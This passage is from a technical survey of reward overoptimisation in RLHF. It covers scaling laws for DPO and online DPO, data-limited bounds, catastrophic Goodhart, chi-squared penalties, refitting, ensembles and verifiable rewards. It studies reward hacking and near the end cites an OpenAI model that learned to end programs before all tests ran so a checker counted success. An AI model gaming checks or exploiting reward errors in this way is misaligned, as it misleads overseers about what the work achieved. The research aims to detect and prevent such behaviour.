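where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the first reference policy. Keeping that reference and lowering the weight to $\beta/k$ gives the same optimum. In practice, lowering the weight on this schedule worked better than keeping it fixed, but resets worked better still. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy close to the good region it found in the previous round. The exact optimum is therefore an incomplete guide to where training ends up.

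### The same decline without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this prevents the fall in true reward. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. They then measured how often GPT-4 judged the models' summaries better than those in the dataset.

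Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the model diverged from its reference policy. Runs with a weak constraint on divergence often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model diverged furthest at the same $\beta$ and began to get worse almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed margin and rises beyond it.

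The OpenAI team's formula for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form that fit best-of-n sampling, fit about as well as the team's reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't show which of those two formulas is better.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the comparisons not determining how much probability the policy should give to unjudged responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The loss uses the reference policy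 only for the judged responses, so it doesn't penalise the second solution for moving nearly all the probability to the third response.

In a small artificial task with a single recorded comparison, all three methods gave substantial probability to sequences outside the training data. The amount varied a lot between runs, as one would expect if many policies minimise the same loss.

None of these runs used reinforcement learning or followed the gradient of a separate reward model, so the decline doesn't depend on either. It requires only a limited set of preference comparisons and a policy that can produce outputs they don't cover.

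Training on new responses doesn't necessarily prevent the true reward from falling either. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs for a language model to judge. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold evaluator. With a four-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the gold evaluator would prefer a story from the policy at its peak about 85% of the time.

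Judges that gave only a verdict were less accurate on a fixed test set but produced a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold evaluator also gives only a verdict, which may have favoured these judges. A limited check with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The OpenAI team varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of these responses suitable. The policy starts with no information about their rewards and learns only from $M$ comparisons. If its KL divergence is at most $K$, its average gain in gold reward can't exceed

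$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ is the square-root bound applied to the reward. The limit from $M$ arises because each comparison involves two responses, so the data contain information about at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The policy can do no better than choose the best of these, and the largest of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. A better training method can't raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no information about other responses.

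To show that a policy can get close to the limit, the proof takes $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, that is enough to rank 774 responses. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable response it can reach within its divergence budget. This achieves roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

when $K$ and $p\sqrt{2M}$ are large. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the two limits differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$ for large datasets. Random errors in the labels change the constants for small datasets but not the overall rule.

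Divergence beyond about $\log M$ therefore brings little further gain. The table assumes $p = 0.1$ and gives, for each formula, the budget at which the comparisons become the limiting factor.

| Comparisons | Budget from the upper limit (nats) | Budget from the construction (nats) | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 3.3σ |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 3.9σ |
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 3.8 | 4.5σ |
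| 1,000,000 | 12.2 | 5.0 | 4.9σ |

Using ten times as many comparisons adds about 2.3 nats by the first formula and 1.15 by the second. Ziegler's team used 12 times as many comparisons for summarisation as for style, which would justify at most 2.5 more nats. A thousandfold increase in data raises the maximum gain by only about 50%.

The theorem shows only that extra divergence is useless, not that it is harmful. In the proof's construction, the proxy is the exact average gold reward given the comparisons, so optimising it further can't lower the expected gold reward. The expected gold reward can fall only if the proxy scores some responses higher than the data justify, as fitted networks do. A developer who exceeds the budget therefore has little to gain and, with a real reward model, risks lowering the gold reward.

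Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n sampling for many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also reweighted the same responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ to approximate the KL-penalised optimum.

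For the smallest proxy with best-of-n sampling, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, one in $\sqrt{M}$ 80.3% and one in $M$ 57.1%. The difference between the first two was not significant, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fit this proxy slightly better. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the benefit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

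The fits cover only the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so the advice to increase the budget with $\log M$ still depends mainly on the theory. Each prompt supplied 300 pairs, so the number of prompts grew from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons increased, and some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts. The rewards came from a gold model instead of people, and their distribution was not quite normal.

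Most importantly, the experiment only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and never trained a policy. PPO needs more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a PPO run might still be improving well above the divergences in the table. Developers can use the rule to judge how much a larger dataset should change their KL budget, but they must still measure the true reward to find the starting value.

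## Where the KL penalty fails, and what is done to the reward model

A KL budget limits how far a policy moves from the reference policy, whether it moves towards better responses or towards ones the reward model overrates. How much of the budget a move uses depends only on how probable those responses were under the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy uses a certain phrase in one response out of 1,000, and the reward model overrates every response that contains it. A policy that always uses the phrase, and otherwise writes as before, makes each of those responses 1,000 times more probable. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, which is within the 10 nats that Ziegler's team allowed for cheerful writing. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.69 points, so always using the phrase increases the penalized reward if it raises the average score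 by more than that.

If the reference policy would give the best answer to a hard question once in a million attempts, a policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats on that question, which is over the budget. The divergence in each case would be the same if the phrase were helpful and the answer wrong.

Amplifying a fault that the reference policy already has adds even less KL divergence. If the reference policy agrees with a user's mistaken claim a third of the time, always agreeing adds only 1.1 nats. A real improvement can add far more because it changes many tokens slightly. For example, a clearer style that adds 0.1 nats per token adds 20 nats over 200 tokens. The penalty therefore works best against errors that the reference policy almost never makes, such as the improbable 20-token string from the earlier example.

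### Heavy-tailed errors

The square-root bound on the reward model's error assumed that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that there may be no bound without some such assumption.

Their theorem concerns heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target $M$ and any limit $\epsilon > 0$, some policy has a mean proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference policy below $\epsilon$.

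The proof constructs such a policy. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$. The new policy raises that probability to $c/t$ and leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. Responses that score above $t$ now contribute at least $c$ to the mean, because they have a probability of $c/t$ and a score of at least $t$. The KL divergence is at most

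$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

In a heavy-tailed distribution, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL penalty shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. The policy produces extreme scores less and less often, but those scores grow fast enough to keep the mean up.

The table shows the KL penalty with $c = 1$ for a heavy tail, $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, and a light tail, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$. In every entry, the mean score rises by 1 to 1.5 points.

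| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If the true reward is light-tailed, its mean hardly changes under such a policy because the divergence is small. The proxy reward can therefore be enormous while the responses are on average no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them.

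However, weakening the penalty keeps raising the true reward if that reward has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it and have tails like a normal distribution's.

Independence matters as much as the tails do. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is normally distributed with variance 1. The reward model scores responses accurately if their true reward is more than 1 from the average, and adds normal noise with variance 4 to all the others. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. But at very high scores, mediocre responses with lucky errors far outnumber excellent ones, so selecting for higher scores brings the average true reward to 1 and no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the highest scores favour the best of the mediocre responses.)

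To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Pythia's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

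Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a faster version of GCG. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would raise its mean score by less than 0.03 points. For these reward models, such exploits therefore add little reward for a large KL divergence, although a stronger search might find more effective ones.

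Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. If the errors are light-tailed, the researchers think true reward fell in the OpenAI team's measurements because errors and true reward are not independent. Optimising for high scores would then favour responses with features that people dislike. Developers can also rule out the catastrophic case by clipping the reward to a fixed range, but this distorts tasks in which rare, extreme outcomes matter, such as trading shares.

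### The case for chi-squared divergence

Another response is to keep the reward model and change the penalty. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, where KL divergence averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

For the phrase that the reference policy uses once in 1,000 responses, the two measures grow at very different rates.

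| How often the new policy uses the phrase | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 999 |

Chi-squared divergence also has a direct connection to the reward model's error. With $e$ for the error, $\bar e$ for its mean and $s$ for its standard deviation, both under the reference policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \bar e = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right)(e - \bar e)\right] \le s\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

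This bound holds even if the error has fairly heavy tails, as long as its variance is finite. In the earlier example with a dull, a good and an overrated response, the standard deviation $s$ is 0.32. The KL-penalised optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ has a chi-squared divergence of about 740, so the bound is 8.6, which is also how much the error rose.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same inequality to work out how strong the penalty should be. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ on the reference policy's behaviour, and allow any disagreement elsewhere. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and call them $P$ and $T$. Then $P = rT + u$, where the remainder $u$ has variance $1 - r^2$. Applying the inequality to $u$ gives

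$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

If the bracket is positive, the policy is better than the reference policy. The weight on the penalty is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which falls from 0.87 at a correlation of $r = 0.5$ to 0.44 at $r = 0.9$, 0.14 at $r = 0.99$ and zero for a perfect proxy.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply chi-squared divergence to preference training. Their penalty is the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. If $z$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its reference probability, the two solutions are

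$$\text{KL only: } \log z = \frac{r_\phi - c}{\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{KL and chi-squared: } z + \log z = \frac{r_\phi - c'}{\beta}$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants that make the probabilities sum to 1. If scores range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty allows a response to become up to 22,000 times more probable, and the mixed penalty allows at most 11 times. The table applies both to the three-response example.

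| Penalty | Dull | Good | Overrated | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $\beta = 2$ (about its best) | 0.472 | 0.518 | 0.010 | 0.47 |
| KL, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.023 | 0.115 | 0.861 | −4.19 |
| Mixed, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.355 | 0.637 | 0.008 | 0.60 |
| Mixed, $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.077 | 0.903 | 0.020 | 0.80 |

The mixed penalty does better here because the rare response is bad. If that response's true reward were 5, matching its score, the KL-penalised policy at $\beta = 0.5$ would have a mean true reward of 4.42, and the mixed-penalty policy only 0.68. Like KL, chi-squared divergence measures improbability, but it penalises rare responses much more heavily, whether they are good or bad.

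Huang and colleagues built their penalty into a variant of DPO called χPO, which replaces $\log z$ in the loss with $z + \log z$. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
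| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods perform equally well, within the margin of error, at the usual settings in the first row. χPO degrades far less when training is too long or the penalty is too weak. Part of this difference comes from comparing the methods at the same $\beta$, because χPO's mixed penalty is stronger at any given weight.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea with PPO and a separate reward model, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The initial policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty gave 16.81, and with the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. The difference between these two scores is smaller than the variation between the KL runs, so using a penalty mattered far more than the choice of penalty.

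In tasks with many steps, it mattered more whether the penalty compared only individual actions or also the situations they led to. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy can give nearly the usual dose each time and still bring the patient's glucose to dangerous levels. Penalising changes in individual actions didn't improve on the initial policy's score of −72.6, but penalising changes in the situations the policy reached and the actions it took there raised the score to −47.6. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that writes one response, but they can differ for agents that use tools over many steps.

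Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the guarantee from this method is weak. They find the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. In standard deviations, the guaranteed gain becomes

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}$$

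With a correlation $r$ of 0.9, a chi-squared divergence of 4 and a proxy gain of 1.5, the new bound guarantees a true gain of 0.77, compared with 0.70 from the earlier bound. The new method had better worst-case rewards in every environment tested. It refines the argument for using chi-squared divergence, but a developer still has to know $r$.

### Fresh labels and refitting

A stronger penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is reliable. Developers can instead enlarge that region by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model on them. Ziegler's team did this while training their summarisation policies. On Reddit posts, annotators chose the resulting policy's summaries 71% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained only on the original model's output.

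New labels correct the errors the policy is currently exploiting, but they can't correct a mistake that annotators share, such as their preference for copied sentences in that experiment.

Retraining also creates a feedback loop, because the policy's responses determine what the next reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that the ordinary policy gradient leaves out this influence. A policy that took it into account would maximise the proxy reward plus a correction for how each response, once labelled, would change later scores. In a simplified form, for a reward model that learns directly from true rewards $r^*$, the correction is

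$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2$$

The correction lowers the reward for an overrated response and raises it for an underrated one. It is largest for responses whose scores are most sensitive to the reward model's weights, since retraining will change those scores most. Without the correction, the policy can keep exploiting the reward model's errors and fill the new training data with the resulting responses. The researchers call this alignment collapse. In their small simulations, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

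The true reward is unknown in practice, so a second version estimates the correction by comparing successive reward models. If retraining lowered a response's score, the earlier score was probably too high, and the program subtracts a correction.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a one-billion-parameter Llama model over 500 rounds. In each round, the policy generated eight responses to a prompt and learned to imitate the one with the highest corrected score. Another language model supplied the preference labels. A separate judge compared each version's responses with those from standard training on 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Excluding ties, it preferred the version that used the true labels in its correction 63.2% of the time, and the version that estimated the correction 54.6% of the time. Nearly half of the comparisons for the latter were ties.

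The first version has an unfair advantage because it uses the labelling model to choose responses. The second is usable in practice, but its gain is small. The comparison doesn't show whether the standard policy was getting worse from round to round, so the evidence for collapse comes from the simulations.

Developers who can't afford new labels can reuse the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues, who showed that a reward model's best weights change as the policy does, propose refitting it with importance weights. Each old comparison counts in proportion to how much more likely the current policy $\pi$ is to produce that pair:

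$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

If both responses have become twice as probable, the comparison counts four times as much. With enough data, the refitted model is as accurate on the current policy's responses as its architecture allows. Refitting after every update would take too much computation, so the program refits the model at intervals. In tests on summarisation and general instructions, the method beat both DPO and PPO with a fixed reward model.

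The amount of data needed grows quickly as the policy moves. The bound on the refitted model's excess loss is proportional to the largest weight, so if the largest weight grows tenfold, keeping the sampling error the same requires roughly 100 times as many comparisons. Raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1 can reduce this problem by making the weights more even, but it adds some bias. Reweighting also can't supply information about a kind of response that no annotator has judged.

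### Ensembles and adversarial training

A reward model's score gives no indication of how uncertain it is. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random starts, and to distrust responses on which they disagree. With scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and mean $\bar r$, a pessimistic reward is

$$\bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

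Three scores of 4, 4 and 4 give 4, while scores of 2, 4 and 6 give 1.3 if $\lambda = 1$. Taking the lowest score is simpler. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, pessimistic scoring of this kind almost eliminated the fall in true reward under best-of-n sampling. Under PPO it reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

Ensembles can't detect errors that all their members make, and members trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found in *Helping or Herding?* that policies still exploited these shared errors.

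Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate reliability from a single reward model. GRPO and similar methods make a response more or less probable according to the sign of its advantage, so the most damaging errors are those that get the sign wrong. The researchers calculate how much the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the sign:

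$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

Here $A_j$ is the response's advantage, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of the response, and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. The paper's method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a response with an advantage of 0.5 and a representation at distance 2 from the average keeps 60% of its weight. A response at the same distance with an advantage of 0.1 gets a weight of −1, which reverses its contribution to the update.

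The table gives win rates against reference responses, as judged by a larger reward model. The ensemble used three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable.

| Training | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Standard | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

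SignCert-PO helped most where standard training did badly. On the Qwen summaries it made no difference, while a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. The researchers chose every method's settings by the judge's win rate, which a developer without a gold reward model can't do. A reward model can also make an error with high confidence, and then $\Delta_j$ is large and the error keeps most of its weight.

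SignCert-PO also did not replace the KL penalty. With the small Pythia model and a KL weight of 0.001, the true reward collapsed under both standard training and SignCert-PO. At weights of 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than standard training.

Adversarial training looks for the reward model's errors before a policy exploits them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a second policy to write responses that the reward model overrates. They then add those responses to the reward model's training data as rejected examples. Branwen wanted to do a similar search by gradient ascent, but errors found by a policy are more likely to be ones that another policy could reach. Policies trained on the corrected reward model were more stable and took longer to start exploiting it.

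A milder version trains the reward model to give paraphrases of a response similar scores. reWordBench found that this roughly halved the loss of accuracy on altered versions of difficult chat questions. When this reward model was used to choose training responses for a policy, a judge preferred that policy's output in up to 59% of comparisons with a policy based on an ordinary reward model. Conservative Objective Models apply the same principle to engineering designs.

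### Rewards that a program checks

A developer can avoid using a learned reward model if a program can check the answer. The program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run tests on code.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the reasoning abilities of its R1 model in this way in 2025. According to its report, it didn't use a neural reward model at that stage because policies may exploit such a model during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining it would take extra computing power and complicate the process. DeepSeek did use learned reward models in a later stage, for general helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

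R1's training kept a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.001, and the developers regularly replaced the reference policy with the current one. DAPO, a recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published two months later, dropped the penalty. Its developers argued that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on a difficult mathematics competition, with half as many training steps as DeepSeek's method, which scored 47% on the same base model. DAPO also made several other changes, and the published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

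Dr. GRPO, another 2025 recipe, drops the KL penalty because its rewards come from a rule that checks answers. The penalty exists because a learned reward model is reliable only near its training data, and such a rule does not have that limitation. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference policy requires. Mistral's Magistral and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 also dropped it. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept it as an option and reported that the best strength varied by subject, with mathematics benefiting from a weak penalty or none.

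Developers in 2026 still generally keep the KL penalty when rewards are learned. Ono and colleagues used Dr. GRPO as their standard method, whose inventors had removed the KL term for mathematics. But Ono and colleagues had to restore the term when they used a learned reward model, and a weight of 0.001 was too small to prevent collapse.

This pattern suggests that the restraint a policy needs depends on how wrong its reward is. The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues implies the same, since its penalty disappears as the correlation approaches 1.

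### When the checker is wrong

A reward computed by a program can also reward the wrong thing, so it doesn't always remove the need for a KL penalty. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, training on an automatic check of objects, colours and positions lowered image quality by nearly a third unless there was a KL penalty. The check measured those features fairly accurately, but it didn't measure whether the image looked good.

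Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from traffic control. The program rewarded self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles, while the true reward was for shorter journeys. Higher average speed normally means shorter journeys. Without a penalty, however, the cars learned to block the slip roads onto a motorway, which kept the main traffic fast and left other drivers waiting indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380, while training with the best chi-squared penalty raised it to −1,150.

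Tests of code have similar gaps. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned during training to end the program before all the tests had run, which the checker counted as a success.

A calculation shows how each penalty would affect the use of such a trick. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem honestly in 30% of attempts and uses the trick in 0.1%, and the checker gives 1 point for either.

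| New policy | KL (nats) | KL penalty, $\beta = 0.001$ | Chi-squared penalty | Gain in checked reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves it honestly | 1.2 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Always uses the trick | 6.9 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Laidlaw's bound sets the strength of the chi-squared penalty, given the checker's 0.998 correlation with the truth. At that strength, the penalty outweighs the gain from the trick but barely affects honest solutions. The KL penalty at R1's weight is far too small to discourage the trick, though it slightly favours honest solutions. On a harder problem, which the reference policy solves once in a million attempts, it slightly favours the trick instead, because the KL divergence is 13.8 nats for the honest solution and still 6.9 for the trick.

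The condition therefore holds only if "how wrong" includes errors that are rare at the start. Even with a correlation of 0.998, a policy can fail every problem and get full marks. Developers may also overestimate the correlation. If they examined 500 attempts by the reference policy, they would have a 61% chance of seeing no use of the trick, and they would then estimate a correlation of 1 and conclude that the policy needed no restraint. They have a better chance of finding the trick if they watch what the policy does during training, since the trick becomes common once the policy starts to exploit it. They can then correct the checker.
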